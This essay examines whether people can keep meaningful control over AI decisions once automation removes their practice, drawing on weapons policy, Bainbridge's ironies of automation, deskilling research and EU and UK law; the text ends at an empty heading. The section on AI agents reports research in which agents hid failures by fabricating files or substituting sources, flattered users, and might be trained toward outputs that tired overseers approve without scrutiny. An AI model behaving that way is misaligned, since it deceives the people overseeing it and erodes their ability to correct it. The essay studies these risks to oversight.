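# Meaningful human control when people no longer practise the task: can they still oversee AI decisions?

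## What meaningful human control is and what it asks of a person

People have meaningful human control over an automated system when their control is enough to direct what it does and to make someone answerable for the result. Being present or giving formal approval is not enough. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum that the British campaign group Article 36 wrote for diplomats in November 2013, contains an example that later writers adopted, in which a weapons operator presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon does not fire unless the operator presses the button, but whatever switches on the light determines when it fires.

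Few people operate weapons, but many now have a similar job. A radiologist signs a report that software has drafted, a caseworker confirms a decision about a benefit, and a programmer approves code that a model wrote. Laws, treaties and company policies rely on an overseer, the person whose job is to watch, check, correct or stop the system. An overseer needs information about the case, time to consider it, competence in the matter and the authority to act. An organisation can decide to provide information, time and authority, but competence comes largely from doing the work, which automation takes away. Whether people can keep meaningful control over decisions they no longer practise making depends first on what the standard requires of them.

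### From weapons to other decisions

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in a dispute with the British government. A minister had told Parliament that weapons systems would always remain under human control, but Ministry of Defence doctrine from 2011 described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step that could be legal. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 replied that a promise of "human control" commits a government to very little, because some human sets the parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements: the operator must have adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a person must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack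 must be accountable for the outcome.

A person can have control in this sense without watching every moment. The November memorandum discusses artillery shells that search an area for a heat signature and strike the first object that matches. The commander positions the search area shortly before launch and cannot intervene afterwards, and the engine of a lorry or a school bus could match the signature just as a tank's could. In Article 36's view, people control such a weapon by programming the target parameters and limiting the area and time in which it operates. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can know what else is in the area.

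In a background paper of April 2016, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 set out the idea more fully. It rests on two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's indication "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" marks a threshold somewhere above that second case, and the group freely admitted that the threshold still needed defining. It proposed four elements:

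- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and the surroundings in which it will operate;
- human judgement and action at the right moment, with a chance to step in while it still matters;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, applied the same four elements to the periods before, during and after a weapon's use. They did not list the operator's skill, though one can read it into "judgement", which presupposes somebody able to judge. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had been more explicit. They studied weapons already in use and included the proper training of operators in their three essential components, alongside the design and testing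 of the weapon.

The phrase spread easily, partly because it was so open to interpretation. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", so control could apply to the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* finds no consensus on the threshold for meaningful control either, and states were still discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2026. The term also came to be used outside the military. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argued that transport, healthcare and the handling of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*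 (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applied the idea to cars that switch between manual and automated driving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to automated decisions about individuals, starting with risk scores for defendants awaiting trial.

### Tracking and tracing

Most of this later work builds on an account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who wanted to give engineers and lawmakers something more definite than a slogan. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process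 through which people act, and apply both requirements to it.

The first becomes *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is how the system would behave if circumstances were different. Suppose a military officer relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact only if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. Its behaviour must then change to fit what the officer has reason to do. A system can have a good record without tracking the relevant facts. In one of their examples, a classifier separates photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it does so by the snow in the background of the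 wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracking does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator's. They also need not be good reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable. Veluwenkamp (2022) identified a further ambiguity, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, and it can rest on a mistake, as when someone takes an umbrella in the false belief that it will rain. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires a system to track normative reasons. If a doctor overseeing an AI system rejects its correct diagnosis in the belief that it is wrong, the doctor has influenced the outcome,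 but on Veluwenkamp's reading that influence would not count towards meaningful control.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in the design or use of an autonomous system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Philosophers use the word "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

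By itself, this definition requires knowledge of the machine and a sense of one's own responsibility, but not skill in the task. Elsewhere in the paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more. Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as assign blame afterwards, so it needs individuals who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" against unwanted outcomes. Designers must ensure that the people along the chain are "technically and psychologically capable of complying with their tasks", which may require new systems of training and licensing. They also describe how the condition can fail even when nobody acts in bad faith. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. As a result, no single person both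 understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add a case closer to lost practice, in which a driver knows they are responsible for an automated car but badly overestimates the car's abilities or their own ability to retake control. Veluwenkamp accordingly restates the tracing condition as requiring a person with the "right cognitive and physical capacities to fit their role". The skill required therefore depends on the role. A commander who decides only where and when to deploy a weapon must understand the weapon and the surroundings, but need not be a good shot. A driver whose role includes *takeover*, which means doing the task oneself when the system fails or somebody withdraws it, must be able to drive. If that ability has faded and the driver has not noticed, the tracing condition has failed, even if the car's owner's manual still names a responsible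 person.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the system will allow them to do what a pilot ought to do, and may be responsible for a later accident if they skip the check. If the pilot could not have known of the problem, responsibility may lie with the designers or others involved earlier. It seems to follow that an employer who automates the tasks that kept an overseer in practice, but still has the overseer sign off on decisions, shares responsibility for what the overseer then misses.

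### Information, time, competence and authority

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when an individual overseer is effective at reducing risk. (They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms here; the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, uses "effective".) In their account, the overseer needs four things. *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects, which a disconnected stop button does not give. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which a person can lose when exhausted or when the job is so dull that the mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* means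 wanting to do the job properly. The first three together make a person morally responsible. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Sterz and colleagues also leave competence out of their four conditions, this time deliberately. They reason that competence means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. They add that an overseer without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, if such a person can be effective at all. The argument is sound as a matter of definition, but it leaves out a practical distinction. Epistemic access can fail because the screen does not show the relevant facts or because the overseer cannot interpret them, and a better screen fixes only the first problem.

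The list of information, time, competence and authority separates causal power from epistemic access. Authority corresponds to causal power if the overseer can use it without penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* specifies that overriding should not harm the overseer's career where managers measure throughput. Information is the part of epistemic access that others can supply. Competence is the skill and knowledge that the overseer brings. Both causal power and epistemic access require time, since an overseer with only a few seconds may not understand a warning or manage to act on it. An overseer who meets all four conditions may still not bother to check the AI's decisions, because the list largely leaves out alertness and motivation. Sterz and colleagues cover these with self-control and fitting intentions.

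Recent specifications disagree about how much competence an overseer needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes it as training that includes cases in which the system is known to be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that builds and tests software, requires much more. Its reviewer must be able to perform the task unaided and must maintain that ability through scheduled practice without the machine. It proposes to measure this with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that someone plants in the work to see whether the reviewer catches them. It also offers a cruder check, which is that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing anything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) falls somewhere between the two. It defines an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene,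 which excludes a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any. But "prepared" could mean a week's course or ten years of practice, and the definition doesn't specify which.

### Five acts and the skill each needs

The disagreement arises partly because "oversight" covers several different acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability. A radiologist reviews the results, and other staff monitor the software's performance over time. The rough outline below is inferred from what each act involves in such a department.

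| Act | In the scan example | Skill in reading scans |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | The radiologist sees a bleed that the software left unmarked | High for a missed bleed; low for a slip such as a report filed under the wrong patient |
| Judging an output | The radiologist decides whether a marked region really is blood | High, though the software has narrowed the search |
| Overriding | The radiologist rejects the finding or writes a different one | Little to reject it; enough to make a diagnosis in order to replace it |
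| Taking over | The software fails and the radiologist reads every scan without it | Full, and at working speed |
| Stopping | The clinical lead suspends the software for a group of patients | Little, given reliable figures on its errors |

Noticing deserves the most attention because the other acts usually depend on it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the *sine qua non* of all oversight. Gaube and colleagues say it requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer detect them and then interpret them correctly. When software misses a bleed on a scan, the only cue is the bleed itself, and finding it takes much the same work as reading the scan from scratch. Judging a region that the software has marked is easier in one respect, because the radiologist knows where to look. It is disputed whether a person who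 could not have found the bleed can still judge it reliably.

*Overriding* an output, which means rejecting or replacing it, takes a keystroke and permission. Doing it at the right times is harder. An overseer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless, so oversight has to be judged by both the errors caught and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound outputs wrongly rejected. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits; error detection; and synergy, in which the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones unchanged, so that the pair does better than either would alone. They rank handover as the least demanding, but it looks more demanding when measured by the person's own skill in the task, because the person doesn't have to find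 the error but does have to do the entire job.

Stopping an AI system often takes less skill than other acts of control. A factory robot can stand still while people work out what went wrong. In an emergency department, patients with suspected bleeds keep arriving after the clinical lead suspends the software. The clinical lead needs little skill with images to give that order, but the radiologists on duty must be skilled enough to read the scans without the software.

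### Failures that look like lost skill

A radiologist who misses a bleed that the software also missed may have lost skill, but there are other possible explanations. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It shows in *unaided performance*, which is how well the person does the task, or catches errors in it, with the AI switched off. If the radiologist finds the bleed on the same scan without the software, the skill is intact and something else caused the miss. More practice at reading scans is the obvious remedy for deskilling, but it may not help with the other causes.

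*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening in the present case. Gaube and colleagues list it separately from skill and authority among the things an overseer needs to intervene, and make it a precondition of safe handover. An excellent radiologist who takes over a queue in the middle of a night shift may not know which patients the software has already cleared or which scan is urgent. That radiologist needs a good display, a briefing and a few minutes to catch up.

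*Automation bias* is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The radiologist has the skill and the scan, but accepts the software's answer instead of searching the image. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity, as participants anchored on the number. Because this effect appears as soon as people see a score, it cannot be the result of gradual skill loss. As one remedy, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to partly counter the anchoring, but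 also makes them like the system less.

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system because it has been reliable. It overlaps with automation bias, and it may be unclear which of the two caused a single missed bleed, but complacency concerns whether the overseer looks at all. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system performs well, and that a long stretch without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Lectures on vigilance do little to change a habit that experience keeps rewarding. Exposure to failures looks more promising. Practice on cases the system gets wrong can make people better at spotting such errors later, and errors planted in the daily work give the overseer something to find.

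Manheim and Homewood list skill atrophy and failures of attention, expertise and situation awareness as distinct ways human control can break down. Over the years, one may lead to another. A radiologist who stops checking the software because it is reliable also stops practising, so complacency can lead to deskilling. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar danger in 1983.

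## The argument that oversight fails when practice stops

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on in case something went wrong. The danger she saw there applies to automated decisions more widely. As a general argument it has four premises:

1. Catching the errors that matter takes skill in the task.
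2. That skill lasts only as long as the person practises.
3. Automation takes away the practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

If all four are true, overseers eventually lose too much skill to exercise meaningful control, even when they have the information, time and authority to do so. A hospital might give a radiologist a clear display, ten minutes for each scan and full power to reject the software's findings. The radiologist would still miss the bleed that the software missed, because finding it takes a skill they no longer practise. People who start work after the hospital adopts the software have no skill to lose, but if practice is also the only way to gain it, they end up in the same position. This is *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work during training.

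"The errors that matter" means outputs that look sound but are wrong, not slips that anyone could spot or failures that set off an alarm. Gaube and colleagues support only a weaker version of the first premise, that the overseer must understand enough to recognise when action is needed. An overseer might gain that understanding without doing the task.

The argument also depends on how much skill is lost. A radiologist who has lost a little skill may still find nearly every bleed. The conclusion follows only if the overseer's skill falls below the level needed for meaningful control, and that level is still unsettled.

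### Bainbridge's operators

Bainbridge describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them from the process, but still leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operators must watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a once-experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Such an operator waits to see the effect of each correction and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the correction or from a fault in the plant.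 Operators also take over mainly when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary running, and automation has removed the ordinary running in which they could have kept that skill.

Operators need to know how a plant behaves to work out what has gone wrong, and Bainbridge thought this knowledge faded too, since people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. She compares unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because this kind of knowledge develops through using it and seeing whether it worked. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A good safety record in the early years of automation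 is therefore weak evidence against the argument, since it may reflect skills that people acquired before the system arrived.

Bainbridge doubted that operators could monitor automated systems well, for two reasons. First, even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so alarms have to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Second, a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to decide whether its decisions are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". More practice would not solve this second problem, because the task would be just as impossible for an operator in full practice.

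*The ironies of human factors* (2025) credits Bainbridge with the view that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at. Bainbridge put it more mildly, writing that someone monitoring a complicated process has to know what correct behaviour looks like, and that this takes "special training or special displays". She did doubt that operators would keep watching a display if the computer hardly ever failed.

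Bainbridge suggested that operators could make up for lost practice by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training on simulators if that was out of the question, though she warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Operators whose alarms go off all day also get plenty of practice, but the most successful systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training" because people so rarely have to step in. On her account, then, oversight fails if nobody provides the practice, and the expense looks unnecessary when the system works well.

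The paper is five pages long and reports no original experiment. It cites studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, but none that followed operators as their skill faded. It mentions the problem of later generations of operators only as "some concern".

### The argument applied to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and choose their own tools and actions. The paper sums up its thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer".

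The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the job finished. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue, and it produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can review them. Users then stop paying close attention to what they approve. Programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who delegate in this way have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt a claim or consider an alternative, and over time they get worse at doing so. Newcomers may never learn these skills. Experts also rely too much on agents, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language.

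This claim is broader than Bainbridge's because it covers critical thinking in general as well as skill at a particular job. It also combines problems that develop at very different speeds. Fatigue from approving requests can set in within one session and may go away after a break, but a break would not restore lost skill. Both problems fit the slogan, but only lost skill supports the argument about practice.

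Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that has no counterpart in the industrial plant. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. A tired overseer approves a plan because the explanation reads well, where an alert one would read it closely and might withhold approval. If the developer counts the tired overseer's approval as a success, training favours whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The agent's work then becomes harder to scrutinise, so the next round of approvals is an even poorer guide to quality. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want well-checked work. Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking,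 in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, except that the flaw here is in the human rater.

If the loop operates, errors become harder to see just as the overseer becomes worse at seeing them. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and they cite evidence for its parts but do not document an agent that has gone through the whole cycle. In the research they cite, users preferred models that flattered them, and agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. They also point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and conclude that human feedback may not remain a reliable corrective. But the same trend would weaken the loop, since approvals from tired overseers cannot distort training that doesn't use them.

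A sceptic might reply that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues consider the comparison misleading. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and following a plan as it unfolds is much more demanding than judging a document. They cite users' own accounts of failing attention and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and that one study found training for better reasoning made models more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones. Their point about speed seems the strongest, because an overseer who has learned how last year's agent fails may be looking for the wrong errors. The other points suggest that overseeing agents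 is hard at present, but they don't rule out people getting better at it.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, would help, but they don't think these would be enough. Explanations can be wrong, they can anchor people on the agent's answer, and users rarely study them in detail. These tools are also useful only to an overseer who knows enough to assess what they show, and Mitchell and colleagues believe that agents erode this ability.

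This reply assumes that skill has declined, so it can't also be evidence of the decline. It also applies only to tools that leave the judgement to a person. A check that finds errors automatically does not depend on the overseer's skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such checks for properties that need no judgement. They also recommend regular work without the AI, so they, like Bainbridge, must believe that organisations can restore lost practice.

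### From doing the work to managing agents

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published unusually detailed figures on how far its own staff have stopped doing tasks themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person's input.

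The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", meaning work on managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, an automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It counted reviewing and monitoring agents as meta-work, but also planning for them, writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting working methods, so the figure does not measure time spent checking. It is also a share of sessions rather than of the working day, and would leave out an engineer who read an agent's code without opening a session. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes an April survey in which staff reported the same change, with 20% of answers to an open question about daily work describing a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes".

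Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that an employee in engineering and research, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a 168-hour week. An employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours. No amount of skill would let an engineer read it all, so these figures show a shortage of time rather than competence.

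It is harder to tell whether the engineers have lost practice. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, starts from the old safety-research principle that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees take on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, which may exercise their judgement more than routine coding did. There is also no sign so far that the code has become worse. Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code the same people wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, the two kinds did not differ in how often staff later deleted or reversed them.

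That result is reassuring about the present, but it does not address the warning about later generations, because many of the people supervising the agents presumably learned to program before agents could do it for them. Deletions and reversals also leave out errors that nobody has found yet, which are the kind an overseer with declining skills would miss.

Junior employees fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner stresses that these are shares in a company that tripled in size within a year and whose technical hiring was still growing overall. Hochstein nonetheless worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. The juniors who are hired may also learn less from colleagues. An earlier Anthropic study of its staff found that they had begun asking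 Claude first about things they used to ask each other, and one employee remarked that juniors came with questions less often. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy relative to technical expertise. In effect, these managers are assuming that a person can have good judgement about code without much practice in writing it, or that enough candidates will have practised elsewhere.

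Customer data complicates the idea that overseeing AI makes people passive. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, more often let it run without approving each step. Yet they interrupt about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, with experienced users now stepping in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate doesn't show how many errors they missed, but it does show that users who approve less often haven't given up on oversight.

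### Moral judgement as a skill

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, extended the worry about practice to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Drawing on Aristotle, Vallor argued that people develop moral judgement by repeatedly making moral choices and learning from them. If machines take over those choices, the judgement may weaken or never form. An overseer could then remain technically competent but fail to see that acting on a correct output would be wrong.

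In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) give a military example of such a case. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants whom soldiers can lawfully attack, yet miss features of the situation that make it doubtful whether soldiers should attack. Wood and Rebera argue that no list of rules could cover all such features, and that people notice them through character, experience and trained intuition. They conclude that people with well-developed judgement and minimal knowledge of a system can use it responsibly even if nobody fully understands how it works.

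If Vallor is right, this solution weakens the skill it depends on, because officers who leave the choice of targets to a system get less of the experience they need to recognise when to reject its choice. Wood and Rebera mention deskilling among the concerns about opaque autonomous systems and call for training that develops judgement. Their proposal therefore depends on such training being effective even when officers no longer make these decisions every day.

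The argument is harder to test for moral skills than for technical ones. A later scan or operation can confirm that a patient had a bleed, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a moral judgement was right. Automation at work also removes only some of the practice, since people still make moral choices as parents, neighbours and colleagues. It is unclear whether that experience carries over to choosing targets or refusing benefits.

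### What would defeat the argument

The argument needs all four premises, so strong evidence against any one of them would defeat it, at least in the occupation where the evidence was found.

*Catching the errors that matter takes skill in the task.* It would count against this claim if people who cannot do the task caught serious errors as often as practised people do, without rejecting more of the sound outputs. The test would need planted errors that look plausible, because almost anyone can catch an obvious one. It should also give both groups the same information and time, so that a difference in working conditions isn't mistaken for a difference in skill.

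*The skill lasts only with practice.* This premise would fail if people's unaided performance did not decline after years of working with AI. Studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies and of airline pilots test for a loss of unaided skill. Even if there is a loss, the conclusion would not follow if overseers stayed above the threshold, or if a short refresher course could restore the skill before it was needed. For newcomers, the premise would fail if experiments on learners showed that people who trained with AI do as well without it as people who trained by hand.

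*Automation takes away the practice.* An employer could check this by counting how many cases each overseer still handles without the system. The premise would be false wherever overseers still handled enough cases to maintain the skill, or wherever correcting the system's work exercised the same skill as doing the work from the beginning. Anthropic's figures on sessions and agent hours don't show whether either is true.

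*Nothing else replaces the practice.* This premise would be refuted if simulators, seeded errors or scheduled work without the machine kept overseers able to catch errors in a task they rarely do live. A fair test would include faults that the training had not covered, since Bainbridge's main reservation about simulators was that they cannot reproduce unknown faults. This is the most vulnerable of the four premises, because neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues hold it in its strict form. If it is false, oversight can survive automation as long as somebody pays for the practice and makes sure it happens.

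## The case for securing competence by rule

Lawmakers and safety regulators think they can make employers pay for the practice that automation takes away. Without a legal duty, an employer may cut this practice and see no harm for years. A duty puts the same cost on every competitor and gives inspectors something to check before an accident happens.

Existing laws on automated decisions mostly require the overseer to be competent and leave the employer to work out what that takes. The rules for airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators instead set a *practice floor*, the minimum amount of recent hands-on work a person must have done to stay qualified. Anyone who falls below it must make up the gap before working again.

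### The EU's AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses claims for public benefits or ranks job applicants, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system, and Article 26 the deployer, the hospital or office that uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

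- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The list covers information and authority well. It leaves out time, and the only competence it includes is understanding the machine. A provider probably can't supply more than that. A good display and a thorough manual can explain scan-reading software to a radiologist, but they can't give them the ability to find a bleed.

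The Act requires more when a system identifies people remotely by their biometric features, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum work, which are some of the most likely uses. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. A second person can catch a slip by the first, but if neither has compared faces without the software for years, they may well miss the same things.

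Article 26 sets a broader competence requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The duty presumably lasts as long as the overseer holds the job, so a hospital whose radiologists could no longer judge scans would be in breach. But the article provides no way to detect this, because it sets no test, no minimum amount of recent work and no deadline for reassessing a radiologist's competence. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the article requires no comparable record of the overseer's skill. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough,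 although a chart can show only who has authority and not whether that person could still do the work.

It is also unclear what the overseer must be competent in. VDE, a German technology association, ties the "necessary competence" in Article 26 to Article 4 of the Act, which deals with AI literacy. On that reading, the overseer needs knowledge about AI but may not need skill at the task itself, such as reading scans or assessing claims. The requirement would also now be weak. Until July 2026, Article 4 obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), obliges them only to take measures that support AI literacy, and states that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus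 on AI* (2026) explains that stringent obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

VDE's reading is probably too narrow. The amendment did not change Article 26, which has its own wording and applies only to high-risk systems. A court could well decide that somebody who oversees scan-reading software has to be competent at reading scans. Still, a hospital that wanted to do the minimum could argue for the narrower reading.

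Neither article applies yet. The amendment postponed both, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, which include medical devices. For older systems intended for public authorities, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a final deadline of August 2030. The Commission may limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some products whose own safety law protects people at least as well. Neither article applies directly to AI in cars and aircraft, which falls under separate regimes.

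The delay leaves time to fill the gap. The amended Act requires the Commission to request technical standards for the parts of the law that contain both articles. One of those standards could set out how deployers should maintain overseers' skills, without any change to the Act.

### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards that commonly include a right to have a human step in.

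A great deal therefore depends on how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, which the article doesn't define. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 rule out a "token gesture". They call for a person with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

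Competence helps to determine whether the restriction in Article 22 applies at all. A benefits office whose caseworkers can really change a decision falls outside it. If those caseworkers gradually lose the skill to find fault with the software's recommendations, the decisions seem to become solely automated, even though a caseworker still signs each file. In principle, this gives the office a strong reason to keep its caseworkers in practice. It also gives the office a reason to avoid checking whether they still have the skill, and the guidelines contain no test that would force it to check.

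Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act is more permissive than Article 22. Unless a decision relies on especially sensitive data, an organisation may automate it fully, provided that it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

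The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. This comes closer to a test than anything in the AI Act, and an office can easily measure how often its reviewers disagree. But a low rate of disagreement could mean that the reviewers have lost their skill, that they are in a hurry, or that the system is very good. Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a minimum amount of unaided work, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

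### Weapons

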